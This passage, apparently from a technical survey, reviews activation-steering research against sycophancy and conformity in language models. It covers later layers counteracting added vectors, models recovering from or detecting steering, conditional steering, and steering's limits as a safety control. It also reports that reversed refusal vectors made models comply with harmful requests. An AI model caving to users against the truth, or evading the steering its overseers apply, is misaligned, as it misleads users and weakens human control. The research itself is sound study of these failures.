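They then used the tuned lens to estimate the model's preference at ten points in its written reasoning. The preference moved further towards the user's answer when the model ended up agreeing with the user, and away from it when the reasoning corrected an initially sycophantic preference. A vector chosen for its effect on the first answer token may therefore have a different effect by the end of the reasoning, after several hundred tokens of the model's own text.

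## How later layers respond to an added vector

A vector added halfway through a 32-layer model passes through 16 more layers before it affects an answer. Those layers can carry it forward, change its direction or counteract it. Most of the evidence about these effects comes from studies of refusal, factual recall and steering towards unrelated topics, so applying it to social pressure takes some inference.

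### Rescaling, attention and MLPs

Besides the rescaling before each attention and MLP step, the model rescales the residual stream once more before it computes the logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived what the last rescaling does to a logit when an intervention changes the stream:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct change

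S and S′ measure the length of the final stream before and after the intervention, and the direct change is what the intervention itself adds to the logit. Suppose a steering vector is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to it. The stream becomes 2% longer, so S/S′ is about 0.98, and a logit of 20 falls by 0.4 in addition to the direct change. This rescaling shrinks all logits in the same proportion, so by itself it makes the model less confident without changing which answer ranks first.

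Attention heads use the stream in two ways. The query-key path sets how much a head attends to each token, and the value path sets what it copies from there. If a researcher adds αv at every position, the value path turns the addition into

α (Σ aⱼ/rⱼ) vW

where aⱼ is the attention paid to token j, rⱼ is the rescaling at that token and W is the matrix the head uses for copying. The sum is always positive, so the direction vW is the same for every input and only its size varies. What the head directly passes on is therefore another fixed vector, which says no more about the right answer to a particular question than v did.

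Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured how much each path matters for refusal. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B with mean-difference vectors. The steered models refused 97–100% of harmless requests, and when the researchers reversed the vector they complied with 80–85% of harmful ones. The researchers then blocked one path at a time and recorded how many percentage points of these effects disappeared:

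| Blocked path | Average loss (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Where heads attend (query-key) | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| What heads copy (value), including indirect effects | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 23–76 |

Researchers blocked the query-key path by running the model without steering at each step, saving the attention scores and reusing them in the steered run. Steering lost little of its effect, so a refusal vector hardly needs to change where heads attend. If a vector against caving to a user's objection works the same way, the heads will still attend to the objection, and steering will change only what they copy. But caving may depend more on attention than refusal does, because it involves a choice between two parts of the conversation.

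Some heads worked against the steering. Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's vW to find the words it promotes. One head in layer 16 of Gemma promoted synonyms of "forbidden". The words for a head in layer 17 made no sense until the researchers flipped the sign, which gave words related to harm. That head was removing the concept the vector was supposed to add. The researchers suggest this happens because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so a vector that expresses a concept in some heads can express its opposite in others.

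About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer reproduced 85% of the effect. Two other kinds of vector, trained by gradient descent, acted through largely the same connections, although their cosine similarities with each other and with the mean difference were only 0.10 to 0.42. This suggests that if later layers oppose a vector, building one by another method for the same layer may not avoid the problem. The study covers only refusal and provides little evidence about what the MLPs do with the vector. As shown earlier, a neuron with a threshold can pass on a vector's effect for one input and block it for another.

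### The vector at greater depth

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes experiments that tested how long the steering effect depends on the added vector. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between computed. In all 14 cases, from a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network (blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama). The simplest explanation is that later layers keep reading the vector from the residual stream. But the test is indirect, because if layers before the subtraction had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would overshoot and could hide an effect that remained.

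Later layers rotate an added vector considerably, but in a mostly predictable way. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) added mean-difference vectors for concepts such as "London" at layer 28 of a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B. By layer 41, the last, the resulting change in the stream had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the added vector. A single linear formula, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the change for new concepts with a similarity of 0.85. A formula of the same kind reached 0.79 in the original model, before fine-tuning.

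Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output partly reversed the output of the layer before it. The cosine similarity between the two outputs was typically −0.15 to −0.3. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where researchers usually steer. Doubling a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

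The next layer may cancel a steering vector or amplify it, depending on the vector's direction. If the layer responds to a small added vector e by adding λe, the result is (1 + λ)e. For the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the added vector, and around 0.5, which makes it 1.5 times as large.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs large strengths, and that researchers could look for directions the next layer doesn't reverse. They did not test either idea with a steering vector. They rescaled a layer's own contribution, whereas a steering vector is added from outside and may point in a different direction.

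### Components that write against the output

Researchers first noticed this kind of opposition when they deleted parts of a model and its answers changed less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on another prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's leading answer.

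A later attention layer contributed more than before, a response called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one such component in detail, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. The head attends back to that word and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text. It also produces apparent repair, because deleting the components that predict "love" leaves the head with nothing to suppress. In a task about completing sentences with the right name, this head and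 a similar one accounted for 39% of the repair.

Rushing and Nanda extended the search to single heads on ordinary text in several model families. When they deleted a head, later layers made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling alone, because deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, and rescaling then raises all the remaining logits. Some of the rest came from a few neurons that normally erase the head's output, and these differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that repair is unlikely to have one simple mechanism. Other researchers have described entropy neurons, which reduce the model's confidence.

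Suppression seems to develop because it improves ordinary predictions. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how Pythia models performed on the same name task during training. Heads that copy a repeated name appeared first, and for a while the models chose the wrong name more often than chance. Accuracy recovered as a suppressing head developed. Inserting that head's final weights into the early model produced 35–68% of the eventual improvement.

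### Opposition in the undisturbed model

These experiments deleted a component completely, so they could not show whether another component had become active in response or had been counteracting the deleted one all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the disturbance to find out.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the verdict. They then set the core's signal to different doses λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction to the right verdict followed a straight line:

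contribution = own + γλ

For example, suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The contribution is −2 in the undisturbed model, 1 when λ is 0 and 4 when λ is −1. The coefficient γ is the same in all three cases, and deleting the core's signal only removes the negative term it produced. Someone who compared only the normal model with a deletion would see the component switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and could mistake this for compensation.

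Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope, γ, clearly different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, with a negative γ, and 16 were relays, which pass the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three doses and then tested it at two more, where the median prediction error was 9% of each direction's range. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the later component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the coupling can be partly estimated without running the model.

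This is good evidence that some apparent repair is standing opposition. But it comes from one task, measured at one token, and the researchers had selected components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies disturbed the models in different ways.

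### What the accounts predict for steering

If a backup component takes over only after a large enough loss, weak steering should work as intended, but increasing the strength past that point should add little effect. If later components always oppose changes, they should undo the same fraction of the effect at every strength. Suppose a vector should lower a wrong answer's logit by 4 and later components undo half of every change. The logit then falls by 2 at the original strength and by 4 at twice the strength. If they undid 70%, as the middle layers of Chinchilla did after a deletion, the vector would need to be about 3.3 times as strong to lower the logit by 4, which could damage the output in the ways described earlier.

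Both kinds of opposition weaken when the change is large. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off once they moved the core's signal past full reversal, and in Patrawala and colleagues' tests the correction began to fade when a layer's output exceeded twice its normal size. Increasing the strength could therefore have little effect at first and then a large one, even without any backup.

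Copy suppression would partly offset steering against caving. When a user names a wrong answer and the model is about to repeat it, that answer is a predicted token that already appears in the text, so a copy-suppression head would lower its logit even without steering. A vector that makes the wrong answer less likely would also weaken this suppression, restoring some of the lost logit. As long as this restores less than the vector removed, it weakens the effect of steering but can't reverse it.

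### Recovery while the model writes

The opposition described so far takes place within the computation of a single token. When a model writes a long answer, its earlier text also becomes part of its input, which gives it another way to depart from the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering five models towards topics unrelated to the question.

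Researchers asked language models to explain everyday and mathematical subjects, and at every token added a sparse autoencoder's vector for an unrelated concept. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while adding a vector for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Its first attempt scored 0 and its second 75, despite a stray reference to Snell's law of optics in the second.

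Llama 3.3 70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of steered responses improved in this way. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Vectors built by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the result isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. These figures include only restarts that the model put into words, not responses that drifted back to the topic without comment.

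McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause and found 26 autoencoder features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question. Setting these features to zero lowered the share of responses with several attempts by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower the rate of successful restarts. The 26 features evidently contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happen when they are set to zero.

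Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the vector. In one comparison, an unsteered Llama given the beginning of an off-topic response restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so the vector makes corrections less likely to succeed.

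The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. With the vector still active, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or some internal process might be counteracting the vector.

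A system prompt telling the model to stop and return to the topic raised the share of responses with several attempts to 31.7%, so a prompt can change how much steering a model undoes. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues did not test vectors meant to make a model safer. Their vectors produced obviously off-topic answers, whereas a model that steering has kept from caving writes an ordinary answer to the question, so the text may contain nothing to trigger a restart. Recovery seems more likely where steering makes the model defend a wrong answer and its written reasoning then exposes the error.

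### Detecting the vector

A model might also respond to the vector itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models, when asked, can detect injected vectors at moderate rates with no false alarms. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a small circuit of attention heads with a similar gating mechanism in three model families.

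Models detect added vectors much more reliably after training. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector and to name its concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1%. The skill was specific to vectors similar to those in training. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of ordinary mean-difference vectors but 0% of random directions of equal length.

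Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent responses counted as failures of steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses made no sense, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often.

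The experiment shows that a model can report a vector accurately and still follow it, presumably because the report and the answer depend on different computations. It doesn't show that detection makes models easier to steer, because the fine-tuning itself raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. None of the models had been trained to answer correctly despite a vector. Such training might produce real resistance.

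### Will steering weaken as models improve?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that more capable models will resist steering more. Steering must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. If more capable models recover from stronger steering but become incoherent at about the same strength, the usable range will shrink and eventually disappear.

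The post includes a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The author asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while adding the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". As theுstrength increased, the author compared how often the model said "owl" with how badly it did on five simple Python questions. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tried on the three smallest models, the range of strengths that produced the wrong answer without incoherence again narrowed with size.

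One vector per question and five coding problems are too little evidence to establish a trend. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer hard to induce even without active resistance. If so, the result matters less for caving, where steering is supposed to protect an answer the model already knows. Commenters objected that the test used the simplest form of steering. One reported no clear decline across Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters with a method that steers through the weights.

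Larger studies disagree about whether steering weakens as models grow. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), mean-difference steering had less effect on refusal in larger models, and the researchers suspected that the extra computation after the steering layer "drowns out" the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in Pythia models. As model size increased from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect more than tripled, though both levelled off after 2.8 billion. In the sycophancy trials described earlier, a vector still lowered Qwen 3 32B's agreement with users by about 21 points. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so these results don't settle the forecast.

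### The missing test for social pressure

Nobody appears to have tested whether suppression or recovery undoes the effect of a vector against sycophancy or conformity. A direct test would be to steer the model at several strengths and measure how much each later component then contributes to the answer the user or peers want. Until then, the link between this research and failed steering against either behaviour is an inference.

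The closest evidence comes from deleting attention heads. Jain and colleagues describe three heads in Gemma 2 9B as interchangeable backups for sycophancy. When they deleted six important heads together, the effect was only about a fifth of the sum of the separate effects, which they attribute to the heads compensating for one another. This is weak evidence for backups. If two heads can replace each other, deleting both should have a larger effect than the sum of the separate deletions, because each head can compensate when only the other is deleted. A smaller joint effect could mean that the heads are successive steps in the same path.

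Compensation for lost heads seems limited in Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues found that deleting a single head that carries the user's opinion raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points. Restoring the pressure-free output of the four most important heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In the peer-pressure patching described earlier, later layers also hardly undid the repair. These interventions removed or replaced the signal that carried the pressure. A steering vector leaves that signal in place and adds another, so later layers may respond to it differently.

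## Trials of conditional and more selective steering

Adding the same vector on every question can block good changes of mind along with bad ones. Several groups have therefore tried to make steering more selective. Some add the vector only when a detector indicates that it is needed. Others rescale the activation, clean up the vector or intervene on fewer parts of the network.

### Adding the vector only when a detector fires

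Conditional steering began with refusal. An ordinary refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which is the problem that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, set out to solve. (This is a different Lee from the author of *Room to Reconsider*.) Their method has five steps:

1. Build a condition vector c from prompts that meet a condition, such as being harmful, and prompts that do not.
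2. Build a behaviour vector v, here for refusal.
3. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely the activation at a chosen layer lines up with c.
4. Compare the result with a threshold, chosen in advance to separate the training prompts as well as possible.
5. If the result is on the side of the threshold that meets the condition, add v for the rest of the response. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

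The intervention is then h′ = h + gαv, where g is 1 if the detector fires and 0 otherwise. Both vectors come from principal component analysis rather than a difference between means. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most.

With this method, a Qwen 1.5 chat model refused 90.7% of 450 new harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, while its refusals of 500 harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 2.2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%.

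Having each condition trigger its own vector helps when features interact. In the earlier example, the two kinds of disagreement needed opposite shifts, and a detector could use the first coordinate to select which shift to apply.

The refusal detector worked on prompts much like those used to build it, but the same procedure failed when *AlphaSteer* (2025) tried it on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Accuracy on both sets was 0% in every model tested.

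Detectors can also miss cases. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested conditional steering on toxic text as a comparison for a method that varies steering strength with the input. The best detectors for three small models had F1 scores of 70–73%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected. If the two are equal, a score of 70% means that 30% of alarms are false and 30% of real cases are missed. The detector often failed to trigger steering, so toxicity fell only slightly.

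### Detecting whether the first answer was right

Caving is harder to detect than a harmful request. Harm is usually visible in the request, but steering only against caving requires determining whether the model's first answer was right.

Lee tested such a detector on two Qwen3 models. Where it judged the first answer to be right, Lee added the vector that makes the model keep its answer. Some versions also added the opposite vector on the remaining questions. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.81. For comparison, Lee also used a perfect detector that had access to the correct answers:

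| Model | Best gain in accuracy, real detector | Gain in accuracy, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

In Qwen3-8B, the steering vector was the main limit, since even perfect detection added only 1.5 points and the real detector achieved two-thirds of that gain. In Qwen3-4B, the vector was very effective, but the real detector achieved only about 6% of the possible gain.

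A worked example shows how detector mistakes consume the gain. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, of which Qwen3-4B first answers 660 correctly, a vector that is always on saves 40 right answers but loses 42 repairs. If the detector fires on a share t of the 40 endangered answers and a share f of the 42 repairs at risk, then

net gain in right answers = 40t − 42f

| Detector | Drops prevented | Repairs lost | Net gain |
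|---|---|---|---|
| None (vector always on) | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Wrong 27% of the time | 29 | 11 | +18 |
| Wrong 43% of the time | 23 | 18 | +5 |

If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 corresponds to an error rate of about 27% on both right and wrong answers. A detector with that error rate would gain 1.8 points, well above the 0.4 that Lee found. The gain in the last row, 0.5 points, is much closer to Lee's result.

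The detector probably does worse on the answers that a challenge could change. AUROC counts every answer, including the many confident ones that a challenge would never change. Lee's confidence measurements showed that the right answers a model drops tend to be those it was less sure of, and these are harder for a detector to distinguish from wrong answers.

The example uses only the vector that makes the model keep its answer, which can add at most about 4 points. The 6.9-point gain with a perfect detector therefore probably includes additional corrections from the opposite vector.

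The detector's mistakes could do more harm if the model reasons before it replies. At the rates Lee measured with long replies, a challenge causes about 90 drops and 147 repairs per 1,000 questions. If the vector again prevented all the drops and 89% of the repairs, using a detector that was wrong 43% of the time would save 51 right answers but lose 56 repairs. This is a projection, because Lee ran the conditional trial without letting the model reason.

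Even with a very good detector, it would be unclear why the system needs the vector. If it can detect that the first answer to a multiple-choice question was right, it can repeat that answer without steering. Steering would be more useful in free conversation, where the reply also has to address what the user said.

### Scaling instead of adding

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) multiply parts of the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. The change therefore depends on what the activation already contains.

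They built 200 pairs of prompts from MMLU questions. Both prompts in a pair include a user's opinion and end with the answer A. In one, A is the option the user suggested, and in the other it is the option the model chose when no user gave an opinion. They subtracted the average difference between the pairs and used principal component analysis to find the 100 or 150 directions along which the remaining differences varied most. While the model writes, they change its activations at one layer to

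h′ = μ + β²p + βr

Here μ is the average difference, sycophantic minus honest, and h − μ is the sum of p, the part along the chosen directions, and r, the rest. Setting β = 1 changes nothing, while β = 1.5 makes p 2.25 times as large and r 1.5 times as large.

Chen and colleagues report that a larger β reduces sycophancy, but they make no claim about the mechanism. The reason isn't obvious, because multiplication strengthens a sycophantic component as readily as an honest one. The formula subtracts μ before scaling and adds it back unscaled, so at β = 1.5 it also subtracts 1.25 times the part of μ along the chosen directions and 0.5 times the rest. The method therefore includes some ordinary mean-difference steering, which could account for part of its effect.

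They compared scaling with several alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of questions. "Honest" answers are those the model gives when the user has no stated opinion. The table shows the largest change each method achieved, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, and how consistently honesty rose with the setting (+1 would be a perfect ordering):

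| Method | Fall in sycophancy (points) | Rise in honesty (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 15.4 | 13.5 | +0.92 |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.2 | 8.2 | −0.12 |
| Angular steering | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.29 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.4 | 11.7 | +0.46 |

Scaling reduced sycophancy only about 2 points more than the mean-difference vector or a prompt with examples did. Its main advantage was that increasing β had a predictable effect, while the mean-difference vector was erratic. At the same strength, subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy on feedback questions from 25.0% to 16.4% in Gemma but raised it from 43.1% to 60.3% in Qwen. On mathematics questions in Gemma, adding and subtracting it at full strength both lowered sycophancy from 57.1% to 18.6%, which looks more like general disruption than control.

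The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the mean-difference vector, because Chen and colleagues included steering strengths that clearly broke the model. At the highest strength, more than half of Gemma's answers to feedback questions were neither honest nor sycophantic.

Angular steering rotates the activation within a plane that contains the mean-difference direction, without changing the activation's length. This can avoid the oversized activations that strong additive steering produces. In this trial, however, rotating by 30 degrees either way raised Gemma's sycophancy on one question set from 61% to at least 95%. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a conditional version that rotates only activations already pointing towards the target feature.

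Scaling needed careful tuning. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.18 at a less suitable layer, to 0.09 with a different number of directions, and to 0.14 when the exponent was raised from 2 to 2.5. This sensitivity suggests the method might not work as well on new models or questions. Honesty also generally rose with β in free-text answers, but each model answered only 30 questions per benchmark.

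A steered model can choose the honest option without recovering the reasoning behind it. In one example, Gemma had to find the probability of drawing three consecutive cards of the same suit. Without steering, it chose the user's wrong option. At β = 1.5 it chose the right one, 12/5,525, but its working gave 44/22,100, which is 11/5,525, and it wrote that its result equalled the option it chose.

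### Selected heads and cleaner vectors

Strong steering often damages a model's writing. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspected the cause was the residual stream, where information from all earlier components mixes. They built mean-difference vectors for six personas, including sycophancy, and looked for the attention heads that contributed most to them. In each model, the same three heads stood out for every persona. Qwen2.5 7B had all three in layer 20, and Llama 3.1 8B had them in layer 14.

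They compared steering these heads with steering at other points in the same models. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. A summary score measured how well each method controlled the persona while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When the prompt told the model to be sycophantic and steering had to suppress this, steering the heads scored 91.4 in Qwen and 91.5 in Llama. Steering the residual stream just after the attention step scored 87.4 in Qwen and 65.2 in Llama. Across all six personas, including both adding and subtracting the persona, steering the heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons.

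Izawa and colleagues also found that common benchmarks can miss the damage. With ordinary residual-stream steering, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. A stable MMLU score in other steering trials is therefore weak evidence that the model still writes normally.

Steering selected heads still amounts to adding a fixed vector. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix W before it joins the residual stream, so adding v₁, v₂ and v₃ to three heads in one layer adds

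v₁W₁ + v₂W₂ + v₃W₃

to the stream, whatever the input. One could add this sum directly and get the same result. The advantage must come from leaving out what the other heads contribute to the ordinary vector, which makes the direction cleaner. The same holds for the attention-head trial by Genadi and colleagues, except that their heads lay in several layers, so the equivalent is one fixed vector per layer.

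A sparse autoencoder can also help clean a vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept only the autoencoder features that differed most between examples with and without a behaviour, then computed the mean difference from what remained. Compared with no steering, the ordinary sycophancy vector moved 16% more responses in the intended direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and the cleaned vectors moved 20–26% more, depending on how many features were kept.

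With 50 prompts, the best of the four cleaned vectors changed only five more responses than the ordinary one. For refusal, all four did slightly worse than the ordinary vector, at 26–32% compared with 34%. Noise may be part of the problem with mean-difference vectors, but these results give little reason to think that removing it solves most of the problem.

### Features that grow with sycophancy

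One can also switch features off instead of using them to build a better vector. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each response three times to make it more sycophantic and three times to make it less so. They kept only the autoencoder features whose average strength rose or stayed level at each step. A feature that appears in sycophantic text by chance is less likely to pass this test.

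Setting a feature to zero addresses uneven doses the same way projection ablation does, but it acts on directions that are only sometimes active.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of the method scored 0.33 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1. Persona vectors scored 0.43, and the better of two system prompts also scored 0.33. These are averages over only 50 scenarios, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.27, and the other nine versions scored between 0.37 and 0.48. Bohacek and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence that the features affect behaviour, and the results support that claim better than they support a practical advantage over prompting.

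### What the selective trials leave untested

Most of these trials can't show whether selective steering preserves wanted behaviour. They used opinion questions, personas set by the prompt, or users whose suggestions always counted as the wrong choice, so a method that made the model reject everything a user said could score well on all of them.

| Method | Failure it could address | Tested for lost corrections | Tested for lost agreement with true statements |
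|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | Uneven doses, interacting features | Yes, by Lee | No |
| PCA-guided scaling | Uneven doses | No | No |
| Selected attention heads | Wrong location, noisy vector | Indirectly, through Genadi and colleagues' accuracy figures | No |
| Cleaned vectors | Noisy vector | No | No |
| Features set to zero | Uneven doses | No | No |

Buchan noted that autoencoder features and head-level steering might pass the dual-stance test that the mean-difference vector failed, but did not try them. Running that test on the existing methods would take little work, since it needs only pairs of opposite statements.

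None of these methods supplies missing information about the answer. Scaling comes closest because its directions capture how the pairs differ from their average, which may include information specific to each question. Scaling could help by strengthening the right answer if it is still present, but if pressure has already replaced it with the user's answer, scaling strengthens the user's answer instead.

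There seems to be no published trial of any of these methods on conformity. The nearest comparison is a method in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) that changes how agents debate by regulating the relationships between them as the debate unfolds. The paper measures harmful conformity, where a correct minority adopts a wrong majority answer, and beneficial conformity, where a wrong minority adopts a correct one. With Qwen3-8B on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the method reduced harmful conformity from 51.4% in an ordinary debate to 18.3% and raised beneficial conformity from 73.9% to 82.5%. Both measures also improved on the other three question sets.

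A model can therefore resist more wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. However, the debate method has an advantage over a steering vector because the agents can continue to exchange arguments about the particular question.

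## Whether steering can serve as a safety control

A safety control has to work in untested cases, including some where a person is trying to defeat it. A lower average rate of caving to pressure doesn't show that steering can do this. Relying on steering also requires an upper limit on how often it fails, and evidence that it works against kinds of pressure its designers didn't use. The steered model must still accept valid corrections, and the vector must not weaken other safeguards.

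### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a steered model faces 300 challenges and never caves. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A perfect score on 300 trials still allows a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million challenges a day would fail on 10,000 of them. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Many of the free-text steering trials used between 16 and 50 prompts. Even with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 17% with 16 prompts and 6% with 50.

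The true limit is higher when the trials resemble one another. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 questions asked ten times each, and whether the model caves depends only on the question. The test then has 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to 9.5%. The limit also applies only to challenges drawn from the same mix as those in the test.

Users can object more than once. If a model caves on 5% of challenges and each one is independent, the chance that it caves at least once in ten is

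1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If steering halves the failure rate per challenge from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one failure in ten challenges falls only from 65% to 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate per challenge has to be about 0.5% or less, and it takes almost 600 trials without a failure to show that the rate is this low.

The outcomes of repeated challenges to one answer are unlikely to be independent. If the model always gives in on the same 5% of questions, the risk that it gives in at least once over ten challenges is still 5%. If it never gives in on half of the questions and gives in 10% of the time on the other half, the risk is 33%. The risk is highest, at 50%, if the model gives in on a different 5% of questions at each challenge.

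The rate per challenge may also change during a conversation, because an earlier apology stays in the context and a persistent user can move from expressing doubt to claiming expertise. A developer therefore has to test whole conversations, and can't reliably calculate the risk per conversation from a single-turn rate.

### Pressure that the designers did not try

Small changes in how pressure arrives can change its effect enormously. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama 3.1 8B the same wrong answers through three kinds of message, with either persuasive arguments or deliberately weak, almost nonsensical ones. The table shows how often the model yielded, by their measure of its internal state:

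| Where the peers' arguments appear | Persuasive arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Assistant messages | 97.75% | 93.0% |
| Output of a software tool | 98.0% | 99.75% |

Weak arguments sway the model almost every time when they arrive as tool output, which may well be how peers' answers reach it in an automated system. A developer who tested a remedy only on user messages would miss this and conclude that weak arguments are a minor problem.

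Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried five system prompts that told the model to resist its peers. The best one reduced yielding by 65 percentage points against the pressure it was designed for, but by only 14 to 28 points against other variants. A steering vector could lose effectiveness in the same way. Tan and colleagues had already found that vectors usually have less effect when an instruction in the prompt pushes the model towards or away from the behaviour.

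A model that is steady on one type of question may not be steady on another. Of the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest on both multiple-choice tests, but it abandoned 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, where it had to recall facts without answer options.

### Effects on refusal and jailbreaks

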